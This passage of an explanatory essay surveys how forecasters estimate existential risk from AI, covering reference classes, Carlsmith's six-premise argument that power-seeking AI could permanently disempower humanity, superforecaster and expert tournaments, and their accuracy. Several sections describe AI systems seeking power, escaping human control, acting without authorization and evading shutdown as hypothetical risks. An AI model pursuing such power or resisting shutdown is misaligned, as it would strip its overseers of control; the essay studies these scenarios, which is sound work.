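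The method of averaging matters almost as much. The averages for new species and known threats are 6.7 and 0.005 percent. Their arithmetic mean is 3.4 percent and their geometric mean is about 0.2 percent, a difference of a factor of 18. Across all his classes, the two methods give 3.8 and 0.03 percent, which differ by a factor of more than 100. More research on historical cases, such as the mammoths, won't settle which rule to use for combining probabilities.

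Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as a tiny chance of an enormous loss, and that very high probabilities of doom require a narrow choice of reference class, since only the megafauna class puts extinction above 50 percent. The first conclusion is less well supported, because nearly all his extinction estimates above 1 percent rely on megafauna, threatened mammals, product recalls or a prior that starts at one half, and a skeptic could reasonably reject each of these.

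### Why the figures for AI control are higher

Freitas-Groff's priors for the share of resources that AI controls run from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. They are this high partly because history contains several transformations but no human extinctions. In the formula for inventions, k is therefore above zero, and an invention that looked potentially transformative has an 18 percent chance of being so. Humans already use about half of the world's land. Governments and companies, which Freitas-Groff treats as a kind of superhuman intelligence because they combine many minds, control large shares of the world's wealth. Forecasts of automation also suggest that AI could do a large part of today's work.

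The measure is also much looser than it sounds. Freitas-Groff explained in the comments that the 5 to 60 percent is an estimate of how much of civilization's future value will depend on what AI systems do. That share can be high even if people keep their autonomy by deciding what those systems do. For example, a company that uses AI for all its accounting would add to the total even if no one had lost control.

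Freitas-Groff also averaged shares of resources with chances of a transformation. His average therefore treats a world in which AI is certain to run a fifth of the economy the same as one with a 20 percent chance that AI runs everything, though the two are very different. The result supports expecting AI to have a large influence, which few people dispute, but it is little evidence of whether that influence would be harmful. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of the future. He said his final estimates for extinction and AI influence were higher than these priors.

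### Is any class close enough?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't act on numbers like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, a trusted theory, or a record of good judgment, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

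They accept that no event has a single correct reference class and call AI's difference from other events "a matter of degree, not kind". For car accidents, they suggest, the estimated risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data an insurer uses, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to forecast, and extinction from AI is harder still. The main unknowns are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and neither the extinction of mammoths nor the industrial revolution is evidence about those.

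Catastrophic asteroid impacts are rare, but people can estimate their likelihood. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an asteroid's size to how often one that size hits and how much damage it does. AI has no equivalent theory linking small failures to large ones.

Freitas-Groff's results support much of this. The top of his range is about 1,700 times the bottom, while the insurer's estimates differ by only 20 percent. A wide range can still inform some decisions. Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times the one-in-a-million benchmark for cancer risk that he cites as a US government standard. But the true risk could lie outside his range, as it could with any set of chosen classes.

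Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with legitimacy. They hold that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of AI models, based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the restriction. They prefer policies that help across many levels of risk, including negligible risk.

A reader replied that this uncertainty also weakens the essay's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone knows that restrictions would increase it. The reader also wanted policies to pass the opposite test, of still being helpful if the risk is high. This is a fair objection to the claim about restrictions, but it doesn't refute the argument about legitimacy.

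### Can a good record make up for a missing class?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can identify which forecasters are good at judging tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better one scores higher under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

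These numbers are so large because the test mixes rare events with common ones. The exaggeration affects only one forecast in a hundred, and chance variation in the other 99 hides it. A test made up of unlikely events would detect the exaggeration far more easily. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 500 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts were almost certainly too high, because accurate forecasts would have less than a 1 percent chance of that result.

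So people can detect exaggerated tail risks, at least for kinds of event with hundreds of cases. But they can't show that someone who is good at judging the chance of a coup, for example, is also good at judging the chance of extinction from AI. This is the reference class problem again, applied to the forecaster instead of the event.

### AI as electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, likens AI to electricity and the internet. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides a technology's path into four stages: new methods, products based on them, early adoption, and adaptation by the rest of society. The essay argues that the later stages are slow. It notes that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use amounted to at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread.

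Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology is about causes. They argue that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, which gives people many chances to intervene, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system, where an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. "Normal technology" looks like a reference class, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they deny sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and putting AI with the normal ones.

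They are partly right, because the claim about control does rest on a causal argument. But the expectation that AI will spread over decades generalizes from how earlier technologies spread, and electricity is a chosen reference class just as mammoths are. This is consistent with their 2024 essay, because they use the class to forecast the speed of adoption, for which there is a record, and not to estimate the probability of extinction.

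The reference class of general-purpose technologies also offers only limited reassurance. Suppose there have been 20 such technologies and none caused extinction. Freitas-Groff's formula then gives a 0.5/21, or 2.4 percent, chance that the next one will. A much lower estimate requires a lower prior or a reason to think AI is controllable, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the second.

Critics have mostly attacked the choice of reference class. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that electricity took a long time to change the economy but doubts that AI belongs in the same class. It argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on their ideas, while AI imitates the thinking itself. It also suggests that social media and smartphones, which became widespread within years, are better comparisons for speed. Its best point is that slow adoption is a fact about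 institutions, so offices might take twenty years to adopt a technology even if it is unlike anything before it.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* puts AI in the class of intelligent, humanlike beings, which people last encountered in the Neanderthals. The comparison sounds more alarming than one with electricity, but it relies on a single example. Of the 18 or so human species that Freitas-Groff considered, Neanderthals are the most likely to have died out because of ours. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) makes the more modest objection that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. If so, forecasts should cover a wider range of outcomes, but they should not necessarily be more frightening.

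There is also disagreement about whether more research could resolve the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that was given about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth until astronomers measured its path more precisely. They think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful goals of its own, is the most speculative risk they discuss. The 2026 reply argues that AI is more like nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold, so more measurement won't remove it.

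Allowing for the possibility that the true risk is zero lowers the base rate considerably. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50 percent chance that threatening inventions can't cause extinction, and otherwise uses Freitas-Groff's prior. After nine safe categories of invention, that chance rises to 84 percent, and the estimated risk from the next category is 0.8 percent, compared with 5 percent under Freitas-Groff's prior alone. Both calculations use the same record, so the difference comes entirely from the forecaster's starting beliefs.

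### Predictions of doom that failed

People often dismiss AI risk on the grounds that the many past predictions of the end of the world were all wrong. This argument is similar to taw's about the Singularity, and using that record as a base rate for extinction has several problems.

Any record of human extinction predictions would show only failures, because nobody would be around to count one that came true. Smaller disasters leave witnesses, and some predictions of them have come true, including warnings of world wars and pandemics.

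Even taken at face value, the record of failed predictions supports less than people claim. By Freitas-Groff's formula, a hundred failed predictions imply about a 0.5 percent chance that the next one is right, and a thousand imply about 0.05 percent, which is still above the bottom of his range. Reaching a thousand also requires counting religious prophecies. Excluding them leaves roughly his class of threatening inventions, for which the estimates are 0.6 to 6.3 percent.

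Some predictions may also have failed because people acted on them. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay gives the example of an asteroid that people expect to deflect. The chance of a collision is then close to zero, but only if they do deflect it, so the low probability would be a bad reason not to. The reader adds that AI has no clear baseline without precautions, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a good product.

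*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the related argument that AI won't bring a sharp break with the past because earlier predictions of sharp breaks were wrong. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would rule out any change larger than those that have already happened. It would have wrongly ruled out the changes brought by farming and, later, by industry.

### Records that only survivors can keep

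The record of failed extinction predictions is subject to what philosophers call an observation selection effect, which arises when the evidence can reach only certain observers. People can never find their own extinction in the historical record, so its absence may make the world look safer than it is.

How much safer is disputed, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 1,000 civilizations each develop 81 threatening inventions that each carry a 5 percent risk of extinction, and another 1,000 develop 81 that each carry a 0.1 percent risk. About 16 of the first group survive, and about 922 of the second. Every survivor has the same record of no extinctions, but one that doesn't know its group should think it very likely belongs to the safer one. In this example, then, a record of survival is still good evidence of low risk.

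Suppose there is only one civilization, and we don't know whether its inventions carry a high or a low risk. Some people would say its survival is evidence that the risk was low, because survival was unlikely if the risk was high. Others would say survival isn't evidence either way, because anyone asking the question must have survived. If the second group is right, the 81 safe inventions don't count as trials. Freitas-Groff's formula then goes back to 0.5/(0 + 1), or 50 percent, which mainly shows how weakly justified the prior was without the data.

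Freitas-Groff thinks the effect matters most for natural risks, which people have had to survive for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks it has much less influence on estimates for recent, human-made threats such as nuclear war. His figures for natural risk also allow a rough check, because humans can observe the extinction of other species without any such bias. He takes those figures from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord:

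| Species | Implied chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| Modern humans, from their survival so far | 2.5 in a million |
| Neanderthals | 5 in a million |
| *Homo erectus* | 0.6 in a million |
| A typical mammal | 1 in a million |

The figure for modern humans falls within the range for the others, so observer selection doesn't seem to have made natural risk look much lower than it is. The evidence from Neanderthals and mammoths about the danger of newcomers also avoids this selection effect, because humans survived to observe their extinction. No comparable check exists for new technologies, because nobody has observed another civilization go extinct from its own inventions.

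### Counting precursors

Since the historical record contains no human extinction, forecasters can count smaller events that might precede one, as astronomers count small asteroids. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without authorization help estimate the frequency of such possible precursors, but not of catastrophe.

To turn precursors into a probability of catastrophe, a forecaster needs to know what fraction of them would grow into something worse. From the same list of deaths, one of Freitas-Groff's curves gave a yearly risk of zero and another gave 1 in 10,000, so the estimate depends heavily on this step. A rise in incidents could mean that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, that companies are running many more of them, or that people have become better at noticing and reporting what they do. Dividing incidents by the number of systems in use would help to separate these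 explanations, but to estimate the fraction that could end in catastrophe, a forecaster would still need an account of how an AI gets from a small unauthorized act to one that people can't reverse.

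## Step-by-step arguments for AI risk and why forecasters disagree

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known account of how AI could permanently take power from people. Carlsmith divides the case into six premises, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them to get about 5 percent by 2070. Superforecasters who considered the same premises gave 1 percent. In two other projects, forecasters who disagreed about the danger argued for weeks or months, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

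### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
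|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
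| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He doubts the second premise mainly because collections of narrow systems might do most of what people want from AI without any single system that plans and understands power.

He found the third premise harder to judge. Developers select systems for how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their goals, so a system could behave well in training and still have the wrong goals. But training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many problems before deployment.

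The fourth premise requires people to have ignored or mishandled earlier warnings. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely than not, because the least careful developers may press on and force others to keep up. The fifth requires humanity to lose control of its future, a much bigger disaster than the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He still gives it 40 percent, because people who have let things get that far are probably not handling the problem well.

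In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

### How small changes multiply

His note gives only the new overall probability, which small changes to several premises could produce. For example, the original estimate doubles if the first five premises have probabilities of 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent. Adding ten percentage points to each of the original five probabilities gives 12 percent, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8 percent.

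When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his overall probability estimates ranged from about 1 percent (0.1 percent in the 2021 draft) to about 40 percent. He says his central estimate varies between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he is thinking about.

Outside reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities. They included Garfinkel, who doubts the long acceleration in economic growth, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who later worked together on *AI 2027*.

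| Premise | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 30% | 65% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 15% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power | 30% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | **5%** | **30%** | **44%** |

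Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's probabilities differ by at most a factor of five on any one premise, but when each multiplies his probabilities together, the results differ by a factor of more than 100. Most of the premises concern things nobody has observed, so there is little data to show that either of them is wrong about any one premise.

Several reviewers, including Kokotajlo, thought that multiplying a long list of probabilities gives too low an answer. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65 percent, well above the 44 percent that his own figures imply.

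### Why a chain may understate the risk

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith's report discusses three ways it can happen.

People may not update enough as they work through the steps of an argument. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will handle AI badly. If they do, each of three steps toward disaster has an 80 percent chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 20 percent chance. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three together gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is 26 percent, because the steps tend to happen together. To get this by multiplication, a forecaster has to treat each step that happens as evidence of bad handling, which raises the probability of the second step to 68 percent and the third to 76 percent.

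People may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 percent can't get above 53 percent for an argument with six premises, or above 12 percent for one with twenty, however strong the evidence is. Reluctance to call a step nearly impossible would inflate the estimate instead. A forecaster who thinks a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance, but writes 10 percent because it sounds more moderate, makes the final estimate a hundred times too high.

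A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For example, researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, even with no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, called 5 percent "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland gives a reason he considers similar to one of Soares's. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, while Lifland would ask what has to go right for the world to reach a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

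An estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on whether its steps are requirements for catastrophe or for safety. Suppose lasting safety requires five achievements, such as a technical solution and an agreement among rival developers, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it. The chance of achieving all five is 33 percent, which leaves a 67 percent chance of falling short. That isn't quite the probability of catastrophe, since the world could go a long time without lasting safety and have no disaster. But forecasters who are unwilling to give probabilities near 100 percent will make the danger look greater with this list, whereas they make it look smaller with Carlsmith's list of steps to catastrophe.

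Carlsmith reworked his argument to check for these effects. One version had three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. Versions framed positively gave a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the format didn't matter, because he had already settled on his answer and was deliberately keeping the versions consistent. He says the exercise does little to remove the bias.

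### Why a detailed story may overstate it

People can also be too easily persuaded by a chain of events. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for rating a detailed story as more likely than a less detailed version of the same story, even though adding details cannot make a story more likely.

Both worries came up in the comments on Carlsmith's (2021) *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the report. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, thought the world already seemed to be heading for this catastrophe, and objected that the report's 5 percent estimate meant being 95 percent sure it won't happen. He argued that if the catastrophe is coming, a careful study shouldn't end up that confident of the opposite, and he suspected a mistake in the method.

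Christiano replied that predicting a specific event is bolder than predicting its absence, because most events described in that much detail never happen. People take this event seriously only because there is an argument for it, so its probability depends on whether the argument is right, which requires several separate things to be true. He also warned against multiplying the probabilities of steps that share a cause. If the steps depend on how hard people are trying to build powerful AI, for instance, a forecaster should estimate that effort directly.

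Gregory Lewis, another commenter, said that good forecasters often break questions about world events into steps. He thought this helped because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events and overreact to early signs, such as a border clash that might lead to a war. Asking how likely each further step is usually lowers the estimate. On this view, the step-by-step method counteracts vivid stories rather than producing them. Lewis added that listing several routes to a disaster can also mislead, since a few routes that each sound possible can make the disaster seem almost inevitable.

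Carlsmith answered Bensinger with an argument close to a base rate. He argued that if Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, people should doubt his next one, even if it turns out to be right. The logic is sound, but it applies here only if predictions of AI catastrophe are like Bob's earlier predictions, which is the reference class problem again.

Carlsmith accepted that other routes to catastrophe exist but doubted that they made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5 percent estimate would become 10 percent. He also said that not dividing an argument into steps can hide how many things it requires, and he expected most people who rejected his total to reject particular premises too. The reviewers' figures mostly support that expectation. Lifland's six probabilities multiply to his overall estimate of 30 percent, so his disagreement with Carlsmith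 is entirely about the premises. Of the three reviewers, only Kokotajlo has a large gap between the product of his probabilities and his overall estimate.

Carlsmith shares some of the skeptics' doubts. He writes that the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of the future like this are generally wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities, but says only that he did so "hazily".

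### Superforecasters on the same premises

To get a view from outside this circle, Open Philanthropy supported a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. The superforecasters first answered the questions on their own, then discussed them on a shared platform, where others joined in, and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives the median answers.

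| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 21 percent. But his combined probability for the last three premises is about 50 times theirs. The biggest difference is over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power, which he considers eight times as likely as they do.

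He considers the last premise partly an ethical question, since it concerns how bad an AI takeover would be. Superforecasters' records on elections and wars are little help in judging that. But replacing their 40 percent for this premise with his 95 percent raises the product of their estimates only to 0.5 percent, so most of the disagreement is about what will happen.

Their overall estimate of 1 percent is five times the product of their medians. They may have felt, like Kokotajlo, that multiplying gave too low an answer, but using medians can produce such a gap by itself. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first person gives them 10 and 80 percent, the second 80 and 10 percent, and the third 10 and 10 percent. The median for each premise is 10 percent, and multiplying those medians gives 1 percent. But if each person multiplies their own figures, the results are 8, 8 and 1 percent,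 and the median is 8 percent.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI directly. They gave it a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. If it did arrive by then, they gave a 6 percent chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these figures imply a risk of at least 2.4 percent. The definitions and dates differ from those in the six premises, so the answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith questions whether the definitions explain such a large gap between the AGI and APS forecasts.

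Carlsmith moved only slightly toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions decades away, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. But he acknowledged that it is difficult to judge forecasters by their arguments, because good ones may be better mainly at weighing considerations, and that skill might not show in what they write.

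### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, had compared superforecasters with experts on a larger scale in 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes the comparison, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and discussed the risks from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers in four stages.

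Paying people for accurate forecasts of extinction can't work, because no one would be alive to receive the money. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament's organizers instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The organizers also included dozens of shorter-term questions that they could score within a few years.

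In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant the population falling below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

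The expert estimates for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each subject. In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters differed most on AI. In relative terms, the experts' estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Participants who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for nuclear war and disease too. The groups therefore disagreed at least partly about how likely the worst outcomes are in general, not only about AI.

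The superforecasters' later dates for AGI don't explain much of the difference either. When the organizers asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38 percent to 1 percent, a third of the AI experts' median without that assumption.

The experts were not a representative sample. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on FRI's announcement, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more willing to stay, the experts' median is too high to represent their field.

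Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format people use to state them. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the effect was probably weaker for the tournament's participants, who had either thought about the subject before or were used to working with probabilities. A commenter pointed out that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates enormously.

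Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some blamed the format. Participants debated mostly in written comments, and feedback could take more than a week. One felt no connection with a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, another wanted live calls to explore the disagreements, and a third wanted to focus on fewer questions.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

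The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It took place in April and May 2023, and a version of the report appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were skeptical. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

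Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |

The organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the finding is how little the gap between their estimates shrank, not how large it was. Even that small change overstates the effect of the debate, because many participants gave other reasons for changing their estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

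Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. The calls and the narrower subject also make it less likely that the tournament's clumsy format had kept its participants from agreeing.

The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. In FRI's example of a fairly good crux, a concerned participant starts at 25 percent and thinks some event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. Their estimate would drop to 6.2 percent if it happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by probability, must be 25 percent, because someone who expected their estimate to rise or fall should already have changed it.

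One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. Most of the disagreement was therefore about things the questions for 2030 couldn't settle.

The two groups disagreed little about whether powerful AI is coming. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans cognitively in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of work, and the concerned group's median was 88 percent. But FRI also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

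FRI names four main sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be hard for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The last two resemble the later premises in Carlsmith's list, where the Good Judgment superforecasters also parted ways with him.

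The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a 50 percent fall in population or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40 percent and the skeptics' was 30 percent. FRI changed both the period and the outcomes, so the comparison can't show how much each change narrowed the gap. The skeptics' answers do show that they weren't confident that AI would turn out well. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

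### Is the gap between inside and outside views?

A commenter on FRI's tournament announcement argued roughly that superforecasters trust base rates while AI experts trust causal stories, describing the dispute as one over whether to take the outside or inside view of AI. The commenter guessed that personality explained the disagreement, because experts willing to spend months forecasting the end of the world are probably more open than most people to strange ideas. This was speculation, since the organizers hadn't tested participants' personalities.

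Participants' accounts give the idea some support. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled that many others in the tournament suspected recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Skeptics also mentioned technologies such as the internet that had affected economic growth less than people predicted. These skeptics were reasoning from similar cases, though McCluskey doesn't say that anyone counted the cases.

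In the adversarial collaboration, FRI found that the skeptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Theoretical arguments typically didn't persuade them, but they would revise their views if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real system. One interpretation of FRI's description is that the skeptics place the burden of proof on whoever predicts disaster. However, those quoted in its summary talk about how serious the risk is, not about base rates or the burden of proof.

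The concerned group also argued from history, pointing out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Freitas-Groff's average for this comparison was about 1,300 times his average for asteroids and other known threats, while the two groups' final medians differ by a factor of about 170. So two people who both rely on base rates could easily disagree by as much as these groups did.

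The skeptics made causal arguments. Some said an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans even after AI could do most cognitive work. These are claims about how AI and the economy work, so they would belong in an inside view.

The clearest difference in method was that the concerned group put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting. People probably have this difference in mind when they talk about inside and outside views here, though distrust of long arguments isn't an outside view in the strict sense unless someone has counted how often such arguments turned out to be right. FRI suggests that future research test whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than people who don't.

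By 2030, the answers to most of the collaboration's shorter-term questions will show which group better understood the next few years of AI. FRI leaves open how much this should favor that group's estimate for 2100.

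## How well each approach has predicted AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on extinction risks had answers. These 38 covered subjects including AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The institute's September 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

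### Four surprises about AI

Forecasters in the tournament predicted how well language models would do on three tests and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

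| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts were closer on all four outcomes. Multiplying the ratios between the columns (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) makes these outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. Someone who initially thought either group equally likely to understand AI better would end up more than 98 percent sure that the experts did.

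That calculation treats the four outcomes as independent, but they almost certainly weren't, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all of them. Counting them as a single piece of evidence with a typical ratio of 2.8 lowers the 98 percent to about 74 percent.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on the climate questions. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technical change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. So their AI forecasts may have been better partly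 because they expected rapid change in general, and not only because they knew more about AI.

The institute also compared forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

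This is a good result for trend extrapolation, but the questions suited it, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the jump in AI scores.

These results also do not settle whether outside or inside views work better, because the organizers grouped participants by background rather than method. Many people in each group probably used both views.

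An earlier experiment found a similar pattern on AI. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when AI researchers' forecasts had improved. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from the crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Both crowds were generalists, but Metaculus users may have done better because they followed AI more closely.

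### The 2026 panel

The institute now runs a monthly survey of members of the public and a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them to predict the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year at an 80 percent success rate. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

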